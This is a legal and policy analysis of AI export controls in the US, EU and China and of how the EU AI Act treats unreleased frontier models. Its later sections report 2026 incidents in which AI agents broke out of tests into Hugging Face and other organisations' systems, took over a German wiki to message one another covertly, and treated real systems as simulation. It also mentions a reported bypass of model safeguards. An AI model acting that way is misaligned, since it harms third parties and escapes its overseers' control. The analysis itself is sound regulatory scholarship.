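The most serious difficulty is proving how a system is used. Most of the AI Act's bans depend on what someone does with a system, so a customs officer cannot recognise a banned system by examining it. The same face recognition software can find a kidnapped child or identify everyone at a demonstration. European police may use it to find the child, so a ban on exporting it would deny foreign police a tool that is lawful in the EU. Exporters would ask customers to promise to use it properly, but nobody in Europe could easily check that they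 did.

The torture regulation suggests a workable compromise. One of its lists bans goods with no legitimate use, and the other requires licences for goods that police may use lawfully, such as some electric-shock weapons. For AI, the banned list could include software whose only function is illegal in the EU, such as a program for building face databases from pictures scraped indiscriminately from the internet. Face recognition itself would go on the licence list, which would also settle whether it counts as covert. The ban would not cover most of the sales that Amnesty documented, so much would still depend on how strictly governments licensed everything else.

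### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In a January 2024 White Paper, the Commission proposed adding items to the control list when the international groups failed to agree on them. It did so in September 2025 for quantum computers, advanced chips and other technologies, but not for face recognition. Because the EU no longer has to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the lack of agreement there is now a weaker excuse for leaving surveillance tools off the list. The United States proposed controls on face recognition exports in July 2024.

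The European Commission (2026) launched an overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation in June 2026. In July it opened a public consultation that was due to close on 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The Commission is looking for ways to respond to new security threats while reducing the burden on businesses. According to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, the evaluation also covers whether the Regulation has made European dual-use industries more competitive. That aim can conflict with stricter human rights checks, which take up exporters' time and sometimes lose them the sale.

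Human Rights Watch wants the Commission to enforce the existing rules more firmly. SIPRI recommends case studies that show exporters when the catch-all applies, and specific guidance on cyber-surveillance risks in the manual that licensing authorities use for arms exports. It also wants the EU to control how EU governments buy and use surveillance tools, as well as what companies sell abroad. The Next Web expects the Commission to present a proposal by early 2027.

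## Export controls on frontier models and computing power

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation mostly controls items as they leave the EU, whereas American export law still applies to items after they leave the United States. If a distributor in Dubai lawfully buys servers with Nvidia chips and later resells them to a company in Kazakhstan, it may need a US licence for the resale, even if it has never done business in the United States. In 2026 the US government used this law to restrict access to two frontier models, and then to restrict companies that rent out computing power in other countries.

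### How American export law follows an item

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter works through four questions:

1. Is the item subject to the regulations? It is if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is now. A foreign-made product also counts if it contains enough controlled US content, usually more than 25% of its value, or if it is the direct product of certain US technology, software or equipment.
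2. How is the item classified? The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, for example, and computers that contain them are 4A090. Most ordinary goods are not on the list and rarely need a licence.
3. Who will receive it, where, and for what purpose? Some buyers and uses require a licence even for unlisted items.
4. Does the transaction need a licence? This depends on the answers to the previous two questions, and on whether an exception applies. If the exporter has to apply, BIS may have a policy of refusing such requests or of judging each one on its merits.

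Much of the law's reach comes from its rules on direct products, which can cover goods made abroad with American software and machines. A factory in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips this way, so a chip can be subject to American law without ever entering the United States. BIS has added to these rules several times, including in December 2024 to cover some of the equipment used to make advanced chips.

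A **re-export** is a shipment of an item subject to the regulations from one foreign country to another, such as one from Dubai to Kazakhstan. If the item changes hands or purpose within one foreign country, the change is an **in-country transfer**, and the same rules apply. A **deemed export** is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose.

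A rule that follows an object from owner to owner does not fit easily within the usual grounds for jurisdiction. In 1982 the US government tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the use of American technology did not give the US jurisdiction, some governments ordered their companies to deliver, and the US withdrew the measures within months. The protective principle gives the US a better argument for controlling items with obvious military uses. Most foreign companies comply because BIS can cut them off from American items, which few buyers of AI chips can do without.

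### The January 2025 rule on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's permission. The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put the weights of some advanced models on the control list for the first time.

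The control applied only to closed models, whose developers had not published the weights. It started at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It also covered weights that a company had trained abroad on certain chips subject to the American rules. Companies based in the United States and eighteen allied countries were largely exempt.

No company ever had to follow the control on weights, because in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not formally remove most of the rule,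 including the classification for weights, until November 2026.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By June, customers were also using a related model, Fable 5.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. Such a letter tells one company that a stated transaction now needs a licence. BIS regularly sends them to American chip companies about particular customers in China, and does not publish them. The Anthropic letter was much broader. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere.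 This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, so a German engineer in its San Francisco office, for example, could no longer work with the company's best models.

The government did not publicly explain the order. Press reports said that a US company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It also said that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, although the order concerned foreigners.

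A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model's use by a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The announcement did not include foreign hospitals and power companies, which may run the same vulnerable software. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. A Shenzhen trade office listed the withdrawal among the week's main trade measures in its *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

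Because the letter was secret, lawyers first had to guess its legal basis. Just Security suspected that it relied on a power concerning weapons of mass destruction, but Mayer Brown later reported that the letter cited two other provisions.

The first was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It lets the department impose interim controls, such as by informing a person that a licence is required, so using a letter was not a problem. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. A court would have to decide whether the government could skip that process for two named models.

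The second was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which BIS can use when there is an unacceptable risk of an item being diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern. It is much harder to explain why that concern required a licence for every foreigner, and the firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could argue that a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to avoid, because intelligence services work through front companies and citizens of other countries. That is true, but they could also use an American front company.

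Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from ordinary judicial review of agencies, so challengers usually have to argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The withdrawal made a ruling less likely, because American courts normally dismiss a case once the order no longer affects the plaintiff. They can continue, though, if the government could easily do the same thing again.

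### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter could restrict Anthropic's customers abroad only if using a model on Anthropic's servers counts as an export. The regulations define an export as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. When a customer in Toronto uses a hosted model, the customer sends a question to the data centre and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server.

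The government could argue that the model's answer is itself the export. If a model writes code for breaking into a particular kind of computer, the code or the instructions may themselves be controlled. This is the government's best argument, and it fits the worry about the safeguards, but it covers only certain answers. For example, a Canadian legal assistant who asks for a summary of a contract receives nothing that any export rule controls.

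The government could also say that the model itself is controlled technology, and that giving someone access to it releases that technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any such item. Customers also learn very little about how a model works by talking to it.

BIS had taken the opposite view for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter at the end of June. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that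 legislators think BIS lacks this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has, and an agency can change its interpretation.

If BIS kept to the broad view, any American company that sells AI over the internet could need licences for its foreign customers, and perhaps for foreign staff who maintain its systems. Mayer Brown also describes a narrower interpretation, in which BIS was trying to control only the two models' offensive abilities. The firm suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria in a holding category for items it has not yet classified. All developers would then know which abilities worried the government, instead of finding out by letter.

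### The review of new models before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

OpenAI soon acted as if it needed permission. On 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this and that it wanted a broader release in the coming weeks. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. Later that month CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, which developers had previously decided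 themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' reprint of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret. In November, the administration was refusing to release information about it.

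In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. A developer can refuse a request from the government, but it has seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly objects to the lack of published rules, because an administration with secret criteria can favour friends and punish critics. Some observers suspected that the administration had singled Anthropic out, because the two had been in a separate dispute since February over military use of the company's models.

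The better argument in the system's defence is that no law punishes a developer who declines to take part. OpenAI's wait of only twelve days for approval is weak evidence, since a licence granted quickly is still a licence. The term "licensing" fits a company that expects a letter if it refuses, but it is hard to tell from outside how many companies expect one.

People abroad depend on the framework but cannot read it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign government that wants to test a new American model before its own hospitals and banks use it would need an answer to the last question. The review also excludes models with published weights, a large gap that Cloud Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き*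 (2026) calls a strange dividing line.

Conner wants Congress to replace the system with a statute that would give the executive temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

### Renting chips in another country

American chip controls have long had a similar problem with remote access. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent time on them in someone else's data centre.

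The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment on it. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, and any company whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

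The November rule has a much firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter because its licence requirement attaches to the chips, which cross a border and are subject to American law under the older rules. BIS therefore did not have to decide that renting is an export, as it had in the letter. BIS has no such basis for controlling foreigners' use of a frontier model on a server in Virginia, because nothing physical leaves the country.

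"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s reach the threshold, which equals 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. A customer at the threshold, running at full speed, would need about 154 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore allows fairly substantial work but makes training a frontier model slow.

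Several details make the threshold harder to avoid:

- Data centres count together if their operators network them to work as one.
- The rule appears to add up the computing power of all the covered customers. A Malaysian operator that rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another would exceed the limit.
- A change of use can need a licence too. If the operator buys chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company, the licence requirement applies to the operator, even if it was not a party to the original export.
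- The usual allowance for foreign products with little US content does not apply.

A data centre that was already providing this much computing power must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Its chips left the United States, or the factory in Taiwan, before the rule existed, so BIS can hardly punish the original sale, but it can refuse the operator's next order. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

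The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. BIS can defend the difference because it can supervise American companies more easily. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage that the governments of those five countries are likely to notice.

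BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

The same administration had eased direct sales ten months earlier. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences to send certain chips to China would be refused, and introduced case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of each product, at half the seller's shipments to US customers, and checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to let China have some weaker chips but not the best ones. Under them, a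 Chinese company needs American permission for chips at home and for large amounts of computing power abroad.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China also restricts technology exports, through a two-part catalogue. The first part lists technologies that nobody may export under any circumstances, and the second lists those that need an export licence, according to the translators' introduction to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM)'s *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

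On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which did two things with different legal force.

China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), it would also restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more. The ministries took comments until 15 November. The prohibitions and licence requirements will not be binding until the ministries adopt the final catalogue.

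The announcement also created a duty to register, which applied immediately and will last until the new catalogue takes effect. Companies must use an online system to register new exports of the listed technologies in advance, as well as exports already under way. They have to name the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control while holding it. The ministry can add other cases. The government learns of a deal before it happens, though registration is not a request for permission. Foreign takeovers were already sensitive. In April, Caixin reported that the Chinese government had demanded the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents.

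In an interview reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a ministry spokesperson said the final rules would apply to models when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A company would be exporting the technology if it installed a restricted model on a customer's servers in Jakarta, but not if it kept the model in China and let the customer use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. The rules would also exclude small versions that run on a user's own device. A company that puts a restricted model in its own cloud abroad would need a licence but could get one automatically.

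On remote access, China has therefore adopted the view in BIS's old advisory opinions, four months after the US government departed from it in the Anthropic letter. This suits Chinese developers, who want foreign customers, but it leaves a gap if the aim is to stop dangerous use. A hacker abroad could use a hosted model to find vulnerabilities without the model ever leaving China.

The draft also favours open publication. Technology that is already public stays outside the controls, and publishing a restricted model in future would qualify for an automatic licence. ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to encourage open-source cooperation while keeping AI under human control. These aims conflict for a model that is good at hacking. A company might find it easier to get permission to release such a model to everybody than to export it to one named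 recipient, even though a licence for one recipient gives the government some say over the model's use.

### Three thresholds

The American rule of 2025 and the EU's AI Act both count training operations, while the 2-trillion figure in China counts the parameters in the finished model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for each token would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^13 operations per token. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 830 billion tokens, and 10^26 after about 8.3 trillion, which is less text than developers now commonly use.

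Many large models, however, activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that activated 100 billion at a time would reach 10^25 operations only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and 10^26 after about 170 trillion. It could therefore be on China's restricted list without reaching the EU's threshold. Conversely, training a model with 500 billion parameters, all active, on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That model would exceed both thresholds based on training computation but stay off a Chinese list based on size.

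| Rule | Which models | Use over the internet from abroad | Published weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Closed models from 10^26 operations | Not the target; it controlled weights | Exempt | Never enforced; control on weights rescinded |
| US letter of June 2026 | Two named models | Treated as an export | Did not arise; both were closed | Withdrawn |
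| China's draft catalogue | Large models from 2 trillion parameters, plus certain capabilities | Not an export | Exempt if already public; otherwise automatic licence | Draft; registration duty in force |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed from 10^25 operations | Can count as placing on the EU market | Covered | In force |

A threshold based on parameter count has a practical advantage for export control, because an official can check the number of parameters in the file a company wants to send abroad. The file does not show how many operations the developer used to train the model, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's records for that number.

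Thresholds based on a model's size or training do not measure the abilities that worry the governments. Neither the American letter nor China's planned prohibition on malicious-code technology depended on model size. Mythos worried officials because of what it could do, and a smaller model with the same abilities would have been equally dangerous. Thresholds are still useful because they let a developer tell in advance whether a rule applies to it, which Anthropic could not do in June.

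### Where the controls fail

In practice, none of these export rules restrict published weights. American export law generally does not cover published software and technology, the January 2025 rule exempted open models, and the Chinese draft would automatically license their publication. Once thousands of people have copied a file, no government can recall it. Controls on closed models therefore protect only the lead that closed models have over open ones. If Mythos could find certain vulnerabilities in April and an open model can do so a year later, the control has given people a year to repair the software. That delay can be very useful, but only if somebody uses it, which will be harder for foreign organisations without access to the model.

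Nationality is difficult to check. A company that hosts a model can estimate a user's location from the internet connection, although users can disguise it, but the connection does not reveal citizenship. To follow the letter exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know whether each user was a foreign person under American law, including the staff of corporate customers who signed in through their employer. A passport would not have been enough, since a Brazilian with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person. The second letter exempted the partners' foreign employees, an implicit concession to this problem, because few large American companies could have used the model otherwise.

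Resale weakens the controls on both models and chips. A customer can buy access to a hosted model and resell it through its own website, and the developer then sees only the reseller. For chips, the November rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, so using a middleman does not make the transaction lawful, but the exporter is liable only if it knows about the arrangement. American law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, which is stricter for exporters than the positive knowledge that the European Commission requires for surveillance exports. Still, a chip seller can hardly foresee who will rent from a Malaysian operator two years later, so much depends on whether the operator checks its own customers.

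A Chinese company could also rent from many small data centres, each below the threshold. This would not help much with training a large model, because the sites would need fast links between them, and linked sites count together toward the threshold. It would work better for running a finished model, since each site can serve its own users independently. The rule should therefore slow Chinese companies more in building frontier models than in selling services abroad.

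### What each kind of law is for

Export law controls who may have a model, while the AI Act regulates how its provider must manage its risks. The reported flaw in Anthropic's safeguards illustrates the difference. Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whoever the users are. The AI Office can demand changes and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the EU market. The June letter required Anthropic to keep the models from foreigners, but did not require it to repair anything before offering them to Americans. A criminal in the United States could have bypassed the safeguards in the same way as one abroad.

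Export controls still make sense against some dangers. The American police can reach an American criminal but not a foreign intelligence officer. Rules about a model's behaviour also do little to stop someone who has stolen or bought the weights and can remove the safeguards, so controlling who gets the weights may be the only measure that works in such cases.

The AI Act protects people in the EU, whereas American and Chinese export rules protect the exporting state. A bank in Lyon that depends on an American model has contractual rights against the provider and benefits indirectly from the AI Act. Neither the contract nor the Act helps the bank if the US Commerce Department requires an export licence, because the provider has to obey the department and the bank has no part in the licensing procedure.

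## Frontier models that act across borders

OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible for breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 as an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Export rules control who receives a model, and nobody outside OpenAI had received this one, so the rules offered no protection. The AI Act may not have covered the model either, although loss of control over a frontier model is one of the dangers the Act addresses.

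Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets out the basic duties of every general-purpose model provider, such as documentation, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models, which include reducing the risks, keeping the model secure and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Under Recital 97, the duties apply once the provider places the model on the EU market.

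Article 55 contains no condition about where an incident happens, so a provider whose model is on sale in the EU may have to tell the AI Office if the model damages a hospital's systems in Ohio. But the same provider might not have to report damage to a hospital's systems in Lyon if an unreleased model caused it during a test in California.

### Five cases from 2026

Five cases from three developers became public between July and September 2026.

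| Case | When it happened | Had the developer released the model? | Who was affected | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May 2026 | Unclear | A software registry and its users | None by 18 September |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring 2026 | Unclear | A dormant German website | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 2026 | No, at least for the main model | Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris | Yes |
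| Anthropic, security tests | Disclosed from 30 July 2026 | Selected customers had access to at least one of the models | At least three outside organisations | Unclear |
| Google, security test | May 2026, disclosed in September | Unclear | Three companies | Unclear |

RubyGems is a registry where programmers download Ruby code. On 12 May its operator, Ruby Central, closed the site to new accounts for four days. It also deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information. The independent researchers who exposed the case in September said the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI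 had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

In the wiki case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language site for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The company called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways it did not intend. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks before saying anything. By then, neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said publicly whether the agents ran on a released model.

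News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. Both accounts seem to rest on the same remark by Regnier, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Reuters version is more specific, because Regnier also declined to say when the report had arrived, which would make little sense if there were none.

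The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test of the models' hacking abilities. It involved hundreds of agents, which compromised part of the platform's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and notified the AI Office.

Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by 9 September, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which selected customers could use by the start of July.

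Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed its case on 18 September. Gemini had treated the three companies' systems as part of the exercise.

### The exemption for testing

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act any research, testing or development activity on AI systems and models before they are on the market or in service. Without this exemption, a developer would have to comply with the Act before knowing whether its product worked. Other EU law, including rules on data protection and computer crime, still applies to this work.

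The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. It defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition fits planned trials well, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients. It is a poor fit for an escape, because OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a test site and was not checking whether a system complied with the Act.

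A regulator could argue that the activity stopped being a test when the agents began to act on another company's servers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

Uuk's argument is a good reason to read the exemption narrowly, but it isn't enough to make Article 55 apply. An activity outside the exemption still needs one of the links to the EU in Article 2(1), and for the model duties the only link is placing the model on the market. MLex describes a worry that a model could break out of its test environment and enter the market on its own. Under the Act's definitions it can hardly do so, because placing a model on the market means that someone supplies it in the course of business. An agent that breaks into a server in Paris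 has not been supplied to anyone there. The output rule does not make Article 55 apply either, because it covers systems and not models.

The dispute over real-world testing therefore matters less for frontier models than the public debate suggests. Articles 53 to 55 apply only to models on the EU market, and the Article 2(8) exemption ends once a model is on that market.

### Use inside the company

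A developer that uses a model in its own business may be placing it on the market, even without releasing it. Companies often use models internally for months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and the evaluator METR estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Pistillo, who cites both figures, calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers such internal deployment. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, expressly covers internal use by requiring large developers to manage the catastrophic risks from it.

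If a company in California gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin, it has arguably put the agent into service in the EU, even though no customer has seen it, because the agent is for the company's own use there.

Pistillo also considers a case in which the company runs the system in California to do AI research and sends the results to engineers in Dublin, who use the results but not the system itself. On this reading, the output rule covers the company because it uses the system's output in the EU.

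Covering the system would achieve little by itself, however, because a coding agent is not normally high-risk. The important duties are those for the model inside it, and Pistillo derives them from Recital 97 in four steps:

1. The developer builds its model into a system, for example by giving it tools and access to the company's code.
2. It puts the system into service for its own use in the EU.
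3. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market too.
4. Articles 53 to 55 therefore apply to the model.

The first step is easy to satisfy because a model without tools or an interface is of little use. Pistillo also argues that any other result would be perverse, because the Act would then cover an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

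The wording provides several counterarguments. Article 2(1)(a) refers to putting *systems* into service but only to placing *models* on the market, which suggests that the legislators saw a difference. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Under Recital 97 itself, the model duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A recital also cannot create duties by itself, so the third step is only as strong as the articles the recital interprets.

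A broader argument can be made without Recital 97. Other EU product laws count the use of goods in a company's own business as commercial activity, so supplying a model to one's own staff might itself count as placing it on the market. Pistillo doubts this because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. But the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give the broader view some support by listing use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market.

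The table applies these arguments to an unreleased systemic-risk model from the Californian company.

| What the company does | Rules for systems | Model duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model in California | Exempt | Do not apply |
| Lets staff in California use it as a coding agent | No link to the EU | Do not apply |
| Sends the agent's results to staff in Dublin | Apply, on Pistillo's reading of the output rule | Probably do not apply |
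| Lets staff in Dublin use the agent | Apply | Apply, if a court follows Recital 97 |
| Sells access to customers in Spain | Apply | Apply |

The model could be equally dangerous in every row. Whether it can break out of a test depends on its abilities and on how well the company has sealed the test environment, not on where the company's engineers work. A company that wanted to keep an experimental model outside the Act could deny its European staff access to it.

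### The exemption for science

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer built "specifically" for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". Unlike the testing exemption, it does not end when the developer starts to use the model. A company might therefore argue that a model it uses only for AI research never comes under the Act, even if its whole research department in Dublin uses it.

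Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because the words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that the developer must have built the model only for science. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the system or model is on the market or in service. The Act defines neither, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which draws a similar line. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research aims to develop a product or process and may run at full production scale.

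By analogy, researchers who deliberately train a model to misbehave so they can study how the fault arises are doing scientific research. Much of the work on the inner workings of neural networks would also qualify. A company that uses its best model to build a more capable successor is doing product research, which the exemption would not protect.

A court need not follow a chemicals law when it interprets "scientific research", and the GDPR's recitals interpret the term broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. But even on that reading, the words "specifically" and "sole" in Article 2(6) would exclude a general-purpose model that the company also uses for other work. The exemption is more plausible where a company puts a general-purpose model into a system built for a single experiment, because the article refers to systems "or" models. Pistillo leaves that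 case open.

OpenAI could try this argument, since it called the model in the Hugging Face case a research model. The comparison with REACH would not help OpenAI, because a model that reached another company's servers was not under controlled conditions.

### Duties that begin during training

The Commission also argued to Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". (Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.) Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a similar promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if its risks are acceptable.

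This works well for a model that the company later sells in the EU. On the day of release, the company must be able to show that it managed the risks during training, including the risk that the model escapes. But if the company never releases the model, the duties may never take effect, and so may never apply to the training. A company could then avoid them after a serious accident by keeping the model in-house.

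The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap, because they count everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. OpenAI's duties for a product on sale in the EU could therefore extend to the July test, but only if it made its research model from the same run as that product. The AI Office can ask OpenAI whether it did, but outsiders have no easy way to find out.

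### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends first on whether the EU's AI Act applies. OpenAI already has duties under the Act for the models it sells in the EU. To apply the Act to the research model, the AI Office would have to show that OpenAI's staff in the EU used it or that it came from the same pre-training run as a released model. Either fact would also rule out the exemption for testing before release, because the model would then count as released.

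The next condition is a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined and that businesses have criticised them for it. Applied to Hugging Face, they give mixed results:

- **Death or serious harm to health.** Nothing suggests this.
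- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Many developers depend on Hugging Face, but it would be hard to call a breach irreversible if the company could repair it.
- **Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.** This is plausible if the agents reached personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.
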